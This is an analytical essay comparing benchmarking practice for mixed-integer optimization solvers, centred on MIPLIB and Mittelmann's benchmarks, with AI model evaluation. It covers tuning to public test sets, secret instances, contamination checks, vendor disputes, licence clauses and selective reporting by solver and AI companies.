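The full MIPLIB procedure is too slow for most AI benchmarks. MIPLIB 2017 came out two years after its call for submissions, and MIPLIB 2024 was still unfinished more than a year after submissions closed. FrontierMath went from a serious challenge to nearly solved in about the same time.

Some steps take very little time, however. *Benchmarks selection*, from the French computer science laboratory CRIL, describes a much simpler procedure for a 2026 contest between solvers for problems made up of yes-or-no decisions. The organisers sort the instances into families and randomly choose the same number from each where possible. No submitter may supply more than 5% of the set. An AI benchmark maker could do this in an afternoon. It would help most with sets that contain many versions of the same question, where Qiu found that 100 problems could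 provide as little information as 13 unrelated ones.

Balancing the set across the results of many systems is less worthwhile. Gleixner and colleagues describe their performance data as a snapshot of the algorithms of the time, and a similar snapshot of AI models may be out of date before the benchmark appears. Balancing also required running every solver on every candidate. With agents that cost several dollars per task, that money would probably be better spent on adding tasks or checking them.

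The rule that at least one solver must be able to solve each instance needs changing for AI benchmarks. It keeps out instances that produce only timeouts, but a set limited to what current models can do would become too easy almost at once. A better requirement is that a person has solved the task and that this solution passes the grader. MIPLIB's larger collection includes unsolved instances as a challenge for researchers. An AI benchmark maker could similarly keep tasks that are too hard for now in reserve and move them into the main set as models improve.

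Comparing answers is an easy way to look for errors, though it is less conclusive for AI models than for solvers, since two models often disagree because one of them is wrong. A more useful warning sign is when several strong models from different developers give the same answer and it differs from the official one. The models may share a misconception, so a person still has to decide which answer is right, but can start with a few dozen suspicious questions instead of several thousand. For coding tasks, a reviewer can look at solutions that failed only one test and check whether the task description required the behavior being tested. OpenAI's audit suggests that benchmark makers should do this before release, and again when scores stop rising.

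Numbering versions is the easiest practice to copy, and some AI benchmarks already do it. Benchmark makers should give a changed task list a new number and keep the old list available. They should also publish every model's result on each task. If 20 of 500 tasks turn out to be faulty, anyone can then drop those tasks and recalculate the old scores without rerunning any models. Replacing the faulty tasks does require new runs, at least for the models still in the table.

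A benchmark maker could also announce in advance when it will stop using a set for rankings. MIPLIB has had only an informal seven-year schedule, which was slow enough for the 2010 set to become too easy and has slipped for the 2024 edition. AI benchmarks would need a rule based on scores instead of dates. For example, if reviewers estimate that 6% of the answers are wrong, the maker could stop ranking models by score once the best one passes 90%.

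## How can testers tell whether a system was tuned to the test?

Almost all of the 240 instances in MIPLIB's benchmark set have been public since 2018, so solver developers can study every run on which their program is slow, find the cause and change the code. If the change also speeds up similar problems from customers, the benchmark has served its purpose. A solver is tuned to the test when a change improves its score on those 240 instances without making it more useful. Developers can do this unintentionally, because some changes that improve a benchmark result merely suit its instances.

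### How much settings alone can gain

Alibaba released the solver MindOpt in 2020, according to Huang and colleagues. In *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX Benchmarking Performance Analysis* (2023), the MindOpt team shows what it could achieve with another developer's solver, CPLEX 12.9, by changing only the settings. CPLEX has dozens of settings, which control things like the kinds of extra constraints it derives and how it chooses the variable to split on. The adapter chooses settings based on the characteristics of each instance. The team had worked out these settings on an internal collection of problems that included MIPLIB 2017.

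| Solver | Mean time (seconds) | Solved, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 12.9 with the adapter | 59.6 | 232 |
| Gurobi | 72.1 | 229 |
| COPT | 126 | 212 |
| CPLEX 12.9 with default settings | 163 | 214 |
| OptVerse | 207 | 202 |
| MindOpt | 301 | 196 |

The MindOpt team did its own CPLEX runs and took the other results from Mittelmann's website in December 2023. It used the same type of processor as Mittelmann, so the comparison is probably fair enough. The new settings moved a four-year-old version of CPLEX from third place to first by mean time. On one instance, fhnw-binpack4-48, CPLEX timed out after two hours with its default settings but finished in 2.65 seconds with the adapter.

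Part of the gain is probably luck. In Mittelmann's earlier test with random seeds, taking the fastest of five runs for each instance cut CPLEX's mean time by 41%, although no seed is better than another. Anyone who tries many settings on an instance and keeps the fastest gets the same kind of benefit. The adapter's published tables give a single time for each instance, so they don't show how much of the gain would remain with a new seed.

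But some of the gain is real, at least on these instances. For 11 MIPLIB problems, CPLEX with the adapter found better plans than the best known until then, which luck in timing can't explain. It also makes sense for a customer to tune for its own problems, but a new customer can't tell from these results how well the adapter would work on problems outside the team's collection. The team also reports large gains on two smaller test sets, but it lists settings for individual instances in those sets too, so they aren't an independent check.

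The same report calls tuning to MIPLIB "a common practice among commercial solver teams". MindOpt competed with those teams, so it is not a neutral source. But Gurobi also cited over-tuning when it withdrew from Mittelmann's benchmarks in August 2024.

### Secret instances

Mittelmann considers benchmarks vulnerable to machine learning unless part of the data is hidden from developers. His linear programming set has 65 instances, 49 public and 16 secret. *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2025) compares each solver's result on the public instances with its result on all 65 to "sense any tuning effort".

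One solver in this comparison comes from the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, a public institute in China. The institute calls it XOPT in its own report (SRIBD, 2024). The table also includes MOSEK, an established commercial solver. The numbers are mean times relative to the version of COPT that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), so lower is better. The last column is an estimate from the other two.

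| Solver | 49 public instances | All 65 instances | 16 secret instances (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT (ordinary processor) | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.0 |
| OptVerse | 1.74 | 2.08 | 3.6 |
| MOSEK | 3.63 | 3.93 | 5.0 |
| XOPT | 4.87 | 6.87 | 20 |
| HiGHS | 25.7 | 26.2 | 28 |

The estimate treats the numbers as ratios of ordinary geometric means. In that case, the ratio for all 65 instances, raised to the 65th power, equals the public ratio to the 49th power times the secret ratio to the 16th. For XOPT,

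secret ratio ≈ (6.87⁶⁵ / 4.87⁴⁹)^(1/16) ≈ 20

The estimates are rough because Mittelmann uses shifted geometric means and the formula ignores the shift, but the difference for XOPT is large. It took about 4 times as long as COPT on the public instances and roughly 19 times as long on the secret ones. For OptVerse, the factor rose from 1.4 to about 3.5.

Tuning could explain these numbers, but the secret instances may also be harder for some methods. Mittelmann also runs the 65 instances as a different test, in which a solver must find an optimal corner of the region of permitted plans. There, MOSEK's time relative to COPT rose from 5.95 on the public instances to 7.49 on all 65, and OptVerse's rose from 1.45 to 1.76. By the same formula, both did between two and three times worse on the secret instances than on the public ones, so anyone who suspects OptVerse on this evidence would have to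 suspect MOSEK too.

The GPU solvers' results are better evidence that the public and secret instances differ in kind. One of these solvers, cuPDLP, took 4.13 times as long as COPT's GPU version on the public instances but only 2.22 times as long on all 65. The formula implies that cuPDLP was about three times as fast as COPT's GPU version on the secret instances. Nobody would tune a solver to do worse on the public instances, so the secret ones must suit cuPDLP for some other reason. If a tester chose the secret instances at random from a single pool, they would differ from the public ones only by chance.

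Sixteen instances are also very few. Suppose COPT solves an instance in 15 seconds, another solver fails on it, and the tester records the failure as 15,000 seconds, the time limit. That one failure raises the other solver's mean over the 16 instances by 54%. XOPT failed on 6 of the 65 instances. If four of those failures were on secret instances and were like this one, they would account for the whole change from 4 to 19.

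A solver that fails mostly on secret instances has a problem that users should know about, whatever the cause. XOPT is young. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* gives the version as 0.0.8, and SRIBD's *Wang Longfei*, a profile of one of its engineers, says the team built its solver from scratch in just over three years. A new team naturally tests its program on public problems and fixes the bugs those problems reveal. It may not have intended to game the benchmark, but the solver could still fail on a customer's new problem.

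### Reordering the instances

MIPLIB has no secret instances, so Mittelmann randomly reorders the rows and columns of each instance, which changes how a solver breaks ties. If a developer chose settings that did well on the original files by luck, those settings should lose their advantage on the reordered ones.

Solver developers take similar precautions in their own tests. FICO, for example, changes its seeds after each Xpress release. When a customer sends only one example of a problem, which Berthold says happens very often, the developers also test permuted copies of it to get some idea of how Xpress would do on others from the same application. Random permutations generally make the solver slower, partly because they scatter data that would otherwise be close together in memory. Berthold therefore recommends cyclic shifts, which are like cutting a deck of cards. Nearly all neighbouring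 rows stay together, but the solver still makes different choices.

At the INFORMS meeting in October 2025, Mittelmann presented MIPLIB 2017 results in which OptVerse was faster than COPT. Because the reordering was rather old by then, he made a new one with a different random seed and reran the benchmark. His 2026 slides contain both results.

| Solver | Mean time, October 2025 (seconds) | Mean time, new reordering (seconds) | Solved, October 2025 | Solved, new reordering |
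|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptVerse | 117 | 173 | 218 | 210 |
| COPT | 133 | 101 | 218 | 219 |
| HiGHS | 880 | 743 | 157 | 162 |
| SCIP | 1,175 | 1,003 | 128 | 136 |

OptVerse went from 12% faster than COPT to 71% slower. It needed 48% more time than before, while the other three solvers in the table needed less. Ordinary variability is unlikely to explain this, since Berthold found a 4% spread for Xpress on the same 240 instances.

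However, the order of the rows wasn't the only change. The slides list new solver versions for the rerun and don't name the machine. A faster machine could explain why COPT, HiGHS and SCIP sped up, but not why OptVerse slowed down. A different version of OptVerse could explain that. Mittelmann had received Huawei's solver on 15 October, less than two weeks before the talk and more than three weeks after he received COPT, and the version that Huawei sent later may have been slower for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. At the conference, Mittelmann had preliminary results with the new order, apparently 103 seconds for COPT and 139 for OptVerse. If so, COPT had already overtaken OptVerse by then, and the gap grew in the final run, so the changes in the results may have had more than one cause.

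Mittelmann calls OptVerse "the AI code" and lists over-tuning and machine learning as a potential problem for benchmarks in general, but he has not accused Huawei of tuning. Huawei's paper, *Machine Learning Insides OptVerse AI Solver* (2024), describes how the company built machine learning into the solver and lists the scarcity of real-world instances among the difficulties it wanted to overcome. When instances are scarce, any solver that learns from examples should be treated with caution, because a system that learns from a few hundred public instances can easily pick up their peculiarities.

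The rerun can reveal tuning to the old order only if developers had the old reordered files, or at least chose between solver versions based on results from those files. The slides don't say whether any developer did either. If Huawei had only the original MIPLIB files, both reorderings were equally new to OptVerse, and the result needs a different explanation.

Reordering also doesn't detect some kinds of tuning. It doesn't change an instance's number of rows, columns or coefficients, so a solver could recognise the instance by its size and apply the settings that suit it. The MindOpt team's list of settings would need little change to work this way. Reordering would remove only the part of such a solver's advantage that came from lucky tie-breaking.

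A cleaner experiment would run the October version of OptVerse on one machine with the old order, the new order and a few others. If it were fast only with the old order, that would be strong evidence of tuning. The experiment would take considerable computing time, but not a prohibitive amount. In the rerun, OptVerse left 30 instances unsolved, which alone took 60 hours if each ran to the two-hour limit.

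### Changing the numbers in AI tasks

With language models, the most obvious worry is contamination, meaning that the training data contains the test. This can easily happen by accident, because developers collect much of their training text from the web, where people publish and discuss benchmark questions. Contamination was one of the reasons OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

Testers can look for contamination by changing details of a question that shouldn't affect whether a model can solve it. *VarBench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2024) did this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A language model replaced the numbers in each problem with variables, wrote a short program to calculate the answer from them, and proposed a sensible range for each variable. People checked the results, correcting about 15% of the programs and changing about 60% of the ranges. Qian and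 colleagues then drew new numbers five times and averaged the scores.

| Model | Original GSM8K | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 62.1% |
| Phi 3 Mini | 78.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.1% | 46.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.3% | 17.0% |

All 15 models in the experiment did worse when the problems had new numbers. Qian and colleagues take this as a strong sign of contamination, but their example suggests that the new problems were also harder. In the original, a girl gets $5 each day, buys four lollipops at 25 cents each and saves the rest, so she has $20 after 5 days. In the new version, she gets $68 each day, buys five lollipops at 52 cents each and has $4,970.40 after 76 days. Most people would also make more mistakes on the second problem. Qian and colleagues also mention that the way models process numbers may cause errors.

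Solver testers have less of this difficulty because a reordered instance is still the same problem. To make AI test versions similarly comparable, a tester should choose new numbers that are as easy as the old ones, such as $7 a day, two lollipops at 50 cents and 6 days. If a model solves the original but fails on several such versions, it has probably memorised the answer.

Testers can also compare models with each other. Phi 3 Mini scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the original problems but lower on the new ones. The harder arithmetic in the new problems affects every model, so testers have more reason to suspect tuning when one model's score falls much further than those of models with similar original scores. That model may still just be worse at arithmetic.

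The drops were much smaller on multiple-choice tests, where Qian and colleagues replaced the answer options. On TruthfulQA, no model lost more than 3.3 points, and one gained slightly. That could mean there was less contamination, or that models which had seen the original questions could still answer correctly with the new options.

For some tasks, a tester can write a program that generates new problems from a random seed, with answers that are correct by construction. If the tester chooses the seed after the model is finished, the developer can't have trained on those exact problems. But the developer can use the same program to produce a million practice problems, so a high score may show only that the model is good at the kind of problem the program generates.

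A real software bug is much harder to vary than a word problem. A tester can instead drop the tasks that a model seems to remember and see whether the result changes, as Anthropic did with SWE-bench for Mythos Preview. This check depends on how well the tester can detect memorised tasks, since a model may have learned from a solution without being able to repeat it word for word.

### Secret AI tasks and how they leak

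An AI benchmark maker can also publish some tasks and keep the others secret. Comparing scores on the two groups is most informative if the maker splits the tasks at random. Suppose a benchmark has 400 public and 100 secret tasks, and a model scores 80% on the public tasks and 70% on the secret ones. The 10-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could only barely explain it. With 600 tasks in each group, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

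Testing a second model makes the result easier to interpret, as it did with the solvers. If model B scores 78% on the public tasks and 75% on the secret ones, the secret tasks can't be much harder in general. That leaves about 7 points of model A's drop to explain. Contamination is one possible explanation, but model A may instead be weaker at the specific tasks in the secret group.

Keeping the tasks secret is harder than it is for a solver tester. Mittelmann receives a copy of the solver and runs it on a computer he controls. The instances never leave that computer, and the developer learns only what Mittelmann publishes. (Solver log files can show the size of an instance and how the solver handled it, so a tester who publishes logs has to leave out those for secret instances.)

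Most frontier AI models run only on servers that their developers own or rent, so an outside tester has to send every task, including any files the model needs, through the developer's interface. The developer can then store the tasks. It doesn't receive the official answers, but it could have experts solve the tasks or pay people to write similar ones. It could also easily spot a few hundred long, unusual requests from one account within a day. If the developer trains on its customers' requests, the tasks may end up in the training data even if nobody has looked at them.

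A contract can forbid the developer to keep or use the test requests, but the tester usually can't check whether the developer complies. The leak doesn't affect the first result, because the model was finished before its developer saw the tasks, but it does affect later models from the same company. After a test set has been used on three generations of a company's models, it is no longer really secret from that company, though it may still be secret from a competitor whose models haven't been tested yet. This could unfairly favor the company whose models have been tested most often.

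Models with downloadable weights avoid the problem, because a tester with enough hardware can run them locally, just like a solver. A solver offered only as an online service would have the same problem, because testers would have to send the secret instances to the company.

A developer can also tune to secret tasks without seeing them, by using the scores. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model, and luck makes their scores on the secret tasks vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 will typically score between 5 and 6 points above the average. If the developer releases that version and advertises its score, it has tuned to the test. A tester can prevent most of this by limiting how often each developer may submit, or by testing the released version on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

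### Tasks newer than the model

A model can't have seen a task that didn't exist when its training ended. So testers can use problems from a recent competition, or compare a model's results on problems from before and after the end of its training data. Qian and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Roberts and others that made this comparison with problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Frontier models of the time did substantially worse on problems published after their training data ended.

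A model may score lower on newer problems simply because they are harder. To check, a tester can include a second model whose training data covers both periods. Suppose an older model scores 80% on last year's contest problems and 60% on this year's. If the newer model also scores 20 points lower on this year's problems, they are probably harder. If it scores equally well on both, it is more likely that the older model was trained on last year's problems, although the newer model might have learned this year's answers too.

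New tasks don't stay unseen for long. The abstracts ArXivMath is based on were about three months old when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, but they may already have been in its training data. An agent with internet access may also find a published solution during the test, even if that solution is newer than its training data.

None of these checks would detect that a developer had trained a model on thousands of new tasks that closely resemble a benchmark. The model would do well on secret tasks from the same source, on versions with new numbers and on next month's tasks. That is a real improvement for customers whose work resembles the benchmark, but only a test on a different kind of task would show how little the model had gained on other work.

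## What happens when companies control the results about their own products?

In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar, a mathematician at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a new method for linear programming. Unlike the simplex method, it moves through the interior of the region of permitted plans. Bell Laboratories claimed that it was up to 50 times as fast as simplex, and the news made the front page of the *New York Times*. But AT&T treated its program as a trade secret, so for years nobody outside the company could check that figure. Researchers wrote their own versions from the published description, but at first these were much slower than that, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the claim was wrong or their programs were poor. A few years later, independent programs showed that interior-point methods, as people now call them, do beat simplex on many large problems.

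### Guidelines and code review

Optimization researchers already had rules for reporting such results. *Reporting Computational Experiments in Mathematical Programming* (Crowder, Dembo and Mulvey, 1978) asked authors to describe the program, the machine and the test problems well enough for someone else to repeat the experiment. After the interior-point dispute, a committee revisited the subject in *Guidelines for Reporting Results of Computational Experiments* (Jackson, Boggs and colleagues, 1991), which asked for enough results to justify the author's claims and enough detail to reproduce those results.

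A journal can reject a paper that ignores such guidelines. *Mathematical Programming Computation*, founded in 2009, also has reviewers test the software that authors submit with their articles. It published the articles on MIPLIB 2010 and MIPLIB 2017. But companies mostly publish comparisons with their rivals in brochures, slides and press releases, which aren't refereed. The nearest thing to a referee for commercial solvers was Mittelmann, who ran them himself and put the log files online, but he could do this only as long as the companies let him.

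### Advertising with someone else's tables

The first withdrawal came in 2007, when Dash, which then owned Xpress, asked Mittelmann to leave the solver out after he published a comparison with CPLEX. FICO later bought Xpress and in 2010 wanted it included again. In *Evaluating Optimization Software*, Mittelmann (2023) links the reversal to the appointment of a new product manager.

Gurobi, founded in 2008, advertised results from eight of the benchmarks when it released version 4.5 in 2011, and announced that its solver "consistently outperforms" CPLEX and Xpress. The solver lost to a rival on two of these benchmarks. One was a set of 17 instances called "pathological", on which CPLEX took 0.90 times as long as Gurobi. Gurobi showed the figure but quoted Mittelmann's warning that the set doesn't give a representative impression of the solvers. The other was a linear programming benchmark,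 for which Gurobi explained that the test set was small and the situation rare in practice.

Both explanations may be right. But Gurobi also advertised a 20% lead over CPLEX at detecting problems that have no valid plan, based on a benchmark with only 12 instances. Even if every flaw is real and every number is correct, a company that looks for flaws only in the tests it loses will end up with a flattering selection of results.

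Companies also had some influence on the benchmarks themselves. Mittelmann says he renamed the "difficult" instances "pathological" at the request of Bixby, Gurobi's co-founder. The new name suggests that a bad result on them is weak evidence of a solver's quality. In May 2013, Gurobi took 1.65 times as long as CPLEX on this set.

### The 99 instances

MIPLIB 2017 came out at the INFORMS conference in Phoenix in November 2018. Gurobi had a representative on the committee that chose the 240 benchmark instances, and Mittelmann had just run all of them. At a workshop and on Twitter, Gurobi claimed to be 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress. It implied that the official benchmark had 99 instances and that Mittelmann had done the analysis. Mittelmann's own results on all 240 instances were very different.

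| | CPLEX, time relative to Gurobi | Xpress, time relative to Gurobi |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi's claim, 99 instances | 2.69 | 5.51 |
| Mittelmann, 240 instances, 12 threads | 1.48 | 2.01 |
| Mittelmann, 240 instances, 48 threads | 1.35 | 1.90 |

The claim had two problems besides its attribution. Gurobi had chosen the 99 instances itself, and, according to FICO's *MIP Benchmarking*, it had presented a PAR10 score, which includes a tenfold penalty for timeouts, as a speed factor. FICO objected that a score containing penalties can't show how many times faster one solver is than another. It also complained that Gurobi hadn't named the 99 instances or reported the result for them alongside the result for the full set.

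Mittelmann's table makes it possible to estimate how much the penalty contributed. With 12 threads, Gurobi left 28 of the 240 instances unsolved, CPLEX 45 and Xpress 60. If the table's mean times count timeouts at the limit, counting them at ten times the limit instead multiplies CPLEX's disadvantage by about 10^(17/240), or 1.18, and Xpress's by 10^(32/240), or 1.36. That gives factors of roughly 1.7 for CPLEX and 2.7 for Xpress. An arithmetic PAR10 average would give about 1.6 and 2.1, because timeouts would make up nearly all of the total. Both pairs are well below 2.69 and 5.51, so most of the exaggeration must have come from the choice of instances.

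Gurobi apologised in Mittelmann's session on the last day of the conference. It fully retracted the figures in a written statement dated 7 November, which Mittelmann reproduces in his slides. In the statement, Gurobi admitted that it had selected the subset, which it had thought fair, and that "Prof. Mittelmann only produced the log files". Three of its employees, Tobias Achterberg, Zonghao Gu and Michael Winkler, also drafted a paper, *Good Benchmarking Practices – And What Happens If They Are Ignored*, which uses a comparison that looks reasonable at first glance to show how to reach completely wrong conclusions.

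The correction was unusually quick and thorough, and it worked because outsiders could check the claim. The official set was public, a neutral person had run every solver on it, and the companies Gurobi had misrepresented had experts in the room. The misrepresentation also seems unnecessary, since the correct table had Gurobi in first place by a comfortable margin.

### Who left, and why

IBM and FICO asked Mittelmann to remove their solvers from all his benchmarks. IBM's CPLEX had been in 15 of the 22, and FICO's Xpress in 13. Mittelmann then removed Gurobi's results as well.

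In a blog post of 27 December 2018, Oliver Bastert of FICO wrote that public benchmarks "provide limited value to our customers" and didn't mention the dispute. FICO had promised in *MIP Benchmarking* to keep using Mittelmann's numbers whenever it compared Xpress with competitors. Both companies had good reason to be angry, but they had also been behind in the correct results, and by leaving they stopped the publication of those too. Nobody outside the companies can say whether their anger or their position in the results mattered more in the decision to leave.

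Gurobi kept using the old results in its marketing. A brochure dated February 2019 still had charts of Gurobi's lead over CPLEX and Xpress, this time on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, and labelled them "Tests performed by Prof. Hans Mittelmann" (Gurobi, 2019).

In late November 2019, Mittelmann restored Gurobi to selected benchmarks, at first for a new kind of quadratic problem that Gurobi had just added support for. Meanwhile, solvers from Chinese companies had started to take its place, and Gurobi lost its lead in linear programming. The table gives mean times in the simplex benchmark relative to the fastest listed solver.

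| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1.0 | 2.26 | 1.67 |
| COPT | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| MindOpt | 1.68 | 1.0 | 1.12 |
| OptVerse | – | 1.38 | 2.56 |

Mittelmann says the results changed because he had replaced several problems with harder ones, some competitors had improved their solvers, and some had tuned them to the benchmark's problems. In March 2022 he added 20 secret problems. That year Gurobi moved back ahead of OptVerse, but not the other two.

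In August 2024 Gurobi withdrew from all the benchmarks. MindOpt left the mixed-integer benchmarks in September and, according to Mittelmann's website, the rest on 24 December. Gurobi said it left because many of the test sets were too small by current standards, and because the people running the benchmarks lacked the time and resources to check solutions rigorously or detect over-tuning.

The complaint that the benchmarks are too small is fair for some of them. In October 2024, Mittelmann's convex discrete quadratic benchmark had 31 problems and his nonlinear programming benchmark had 47, so a few lucky runs could change the rankings. The complaint is less convincing for MIPLIB, which had 240 instances, and Gurobi had previously advertised a win on a set of 12.

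The complaint about checking solutions is also partly fair, but it applies to Gurobi too. In October 2023, Mittelmann noted that Gurobi's answers to 16 problems in one quadratic benchmark violated a constraint by more than a millionth, while the violations from its rival SHOT were all below a hundred-millionth. Mittelmann evidently checked some answers, at least in that benchmark.

Gurobi's strongest argument was that solvers were over-tuned to the benchmarks. Two months after Gurobi left, Mittelmann published MIPLIB results for both the original instances and equivalent versions that he had reordered and lightly simplified. The solver Taylor solved 227 of the originals but only 181 of the modified versions, while COPT solved 220 and 217. This suggests that Gurobi was right about over-tuning, but also that Mittelmann had found an easy way to expose it. In the talk where he presented these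 results, Mittelmann called his benchmarks "at a turning point" and said the committee for the next MIPLIB might deal with the issue.

Mittelmann also had few resources. He had a small grant from the US National Science Foundation from 2000 to 2003, and a follow-up proposal failed. In 2003, commercial developers discussed setting up a fund for the work, but CPLEX's developer was not in favour, and he carried on without one. Running one solver through the benchmarks can take three weeks, and in late 2025 his department reduced his access to computers. The companies that benefited from his tables as free advertising could easily have paid for more thorough checks, but a tester who takes their money needs to be able to publish results they dislike.

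Gurobi now advises customers to test solvers on their own problems, which is sound advice that MIPLIB's organisers also give. But Gurobi's *How to Benchmark Optimization Solutions the Right Way* both warns readers about solver marketing and calls Gurobi's product "the world's fastest and most robust optimization solver", a claim whose truth readers can no longer look up.

### What the licences allow

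Licence terms make it hard for others to replace the missing results. Gurobi's *End-User License Agreement* (2025) bars customers from publishing or otherwise making available results from "any benchmarking or comparison of the Product" with a competing solver. A company can test Gurobi against COPT on its own delivery problems, but it can't share the results with anyone else.

The rules for academics are looser. Gurobi allows them to publish as usual if Gurobi is the only commercial solver in the study. To compare it with another commercial solver, they need approval, preferably before they start. Gurobi promises to review the method, not the results. This review could prevent bad comparisons, such as running one solver with default settings and another with tuned ones. But Gurobi is also a competitor in the test, and researchers who expect to need its approval again have a reason to avoid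 displeasing it.

Oracle's *License and Service Agreement* forbids customers to disclose any benchmark results without the company's written consent. Lawyers call such a term a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose benchmark in the 1980s made Oracle's product look slow. According to GAMS, for most commercial solvers the vendor must explicitly approve a comparison before anyone can publish it.

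These clauses can cause problems for the companies that use them. In *Put Our Solver to the Test*, Gurobi regrets that its competitors' licences prevent it from publishing their solvers' results on Gurobi's own library of problems. The companies have also argued about access to each other's software. Mittelmann reports that IBM accused Gurobi of holding a CPLEX licence for years while refusing to give IBM one for Gurobi, and that Gurobi made similar accusations against the others.

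One table in Mittelmann's October 2025 talk has columns for six solvers on 200 nonlinear problems, but the columns for Gurobi and Xpress contain only the note "publication suppressed".

### An anonymous average

GAMS ran three commercial solvers, COPT, CPLEX and Xpress, but not Gurobi, in MIPfeas, its benchmark for finding good plans quickly. By arrangement with the vendors, it reported only a virtual best, a virtual worst and a virtual mean solver, which get the best, worst and average of the three scores on each instance. Mittelmann had already done something similar after 2018, when he listed rough figures for the best commercial solvers without naming them.

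The October 2026 results include the following (lower is better).

| | Arithmetic mean | Shifted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual best commercial solver | 0.031 | 0.0044 |
| Virtual mean | 0.104 | 0.0122 |
| Virtual worst | 0.192 | 0.0202 |
| cuOpt | 0.067 | 0.0088 |
| ReXi | 0.150 | 0.0103 |
| HiGHS | 0.305 | 0.0447 |

HiGHS has worse means than the virtual worst solver, so it must also have worse means than all three commercial solvers on these instances. The virtual mean solver's arithmetic mean equals the average of the three commercial solvers' arithmetic means, so at least one of them must be at 0.104 or above. That means cuOpt, at 0.067, beat at least one commercial solver by that measure.

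The geometric means allow much less. Suppose three commercial solvers have these scores on three instances, in two different cases.

| | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: solver A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Case 1: solver B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Case 1: solver C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Case 2: solver A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 2: solver B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
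| Case 2: solver C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In both cases, the published scores on every instance would be 1 for the virtual best, 2.33 for the virtual mean and 4 for the virtual worst, although the solvers are equally good in the first case and differ by a factor of four in the second. An open-source solver that scored 2.2 on every instance would appear to beat the average commercial solver, but in the first case its geometric mean would be worse than those of all three. So cuOpt's and ReXi's lead over the virtual mean in the right-hand column doesn't prove that either is ahead of any particular product.

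The method also makes progress hard to attribute. In November, GAMS switched to a new version of Xpress and stopped fixing the number of threads. If the virtual mean improves, readers won't know whether Xpress, the extra threads or both were responsible. The anonymous average is still much better than nothing for its main purpose of showing roughly how far the open-source solvers are behind. It doesn't help a customer choose between COPT and Xpress, which is presumably why the vendors could accept it. GAMS also publishes its scripts, so anyone with the licences can make the direct comparison privately.

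GAMS depends on companies for hardware as well as permission. NVIDIA, which develops cuOpt, gave GAMS access to an expensive server. GAMS reports cuOpt's results on that server separately, because the machine would put solvers that run on ordinary processors at a disadvantage. The benchmark's standard machine is also an NVIDIA product, though a much cheaper one. GAMS discloses all this, so readers can take it into account.

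### AI developers and outside testers

AI companies have also had disputes over results that outsiders could not reproduce. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model had passed 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. OpenAI had used an older set of 180 problems, and Epoch used a newer set of 290. If problems in the two sets were equally hard, the 15-point gap would be about four times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

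Epoch mentioned several possible reasons for the gap, including the different problems and OpenAI's more powerful harness and longer computing time. The released model was also not the one that OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI hadn't hidden the ordinary result, since its original chart contained a lower figure close to Epoch's, but it had emphasized a setting that customers couldn't buy. Gurobi's 99 instances were misleading in much the same way, because the runs were real but the company let readers believe the wrong thing about them.

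In the o3 case, OpenAI had also paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had agreed not to disclose the arrangement until around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about it. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. There is no evidence that it trained on them, but an outside benchmark loses much of its value as a check when one of the tested companies has the answers and readers don't know it.

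*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes selection on a larger scale at Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest score would typically be about two standard deviations above the average by chance. Choosing among versions that differ in quality is more defensible, but only if the developer releases the version it chose.

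Meta advertised second place on the leaderboard for Llama 4 Maverick, but the version that ranked there was an experimental one Meta had adapted for conversation. When the site added the version that people could download, it ranked around 32nd. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules. They disputed other parts of the paper's criticism and pointed out that they had openly allowed private testing.

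Solver companies could also choose among versions in private, since each has its own copy of the public instances. But Mittelmann published the result for the version he received, and a company could not send him 27 versions and keep only the best score, as it could if a tester allowed private trials.

More recent results suggest that self-reported scores are not always too high. Anthropic's own Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for two older models were close to those on the public leaderboard, one slightly higher and one lower. But Vals AI's score for GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's harness was far below the one on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard. Outside tests can also have mistakes, so a customer can't assume that the lower score is the right one. Enough detail about both runs would help the customer find the cause of the difference.

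Selective reporting is harder to detect than a wrong score. Anthropic, for example, gave METR far more benchmark scores than the capabilities chapter of its system card contains. With MIPLIB, readers can easily notice when a solver company leaves out 141 of 240 instances. AI developers have no agreed list of benchmarks, so a company can omit its weakest results without breaking a rule, and the omission doesn't stand out.

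### Who can test AI models, and who pays?

For released models, AI testers have much more freedom than solver testers. Anyone with an account and enough money can send a model a thousand tasks. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis routinely publish the scores of rival models by name, and Anthropic includes competitors' results in its own system cards. If OpenAI disliked a tester's results, it could not withdraw from the table as IBM did, unless it closed the tester's account.

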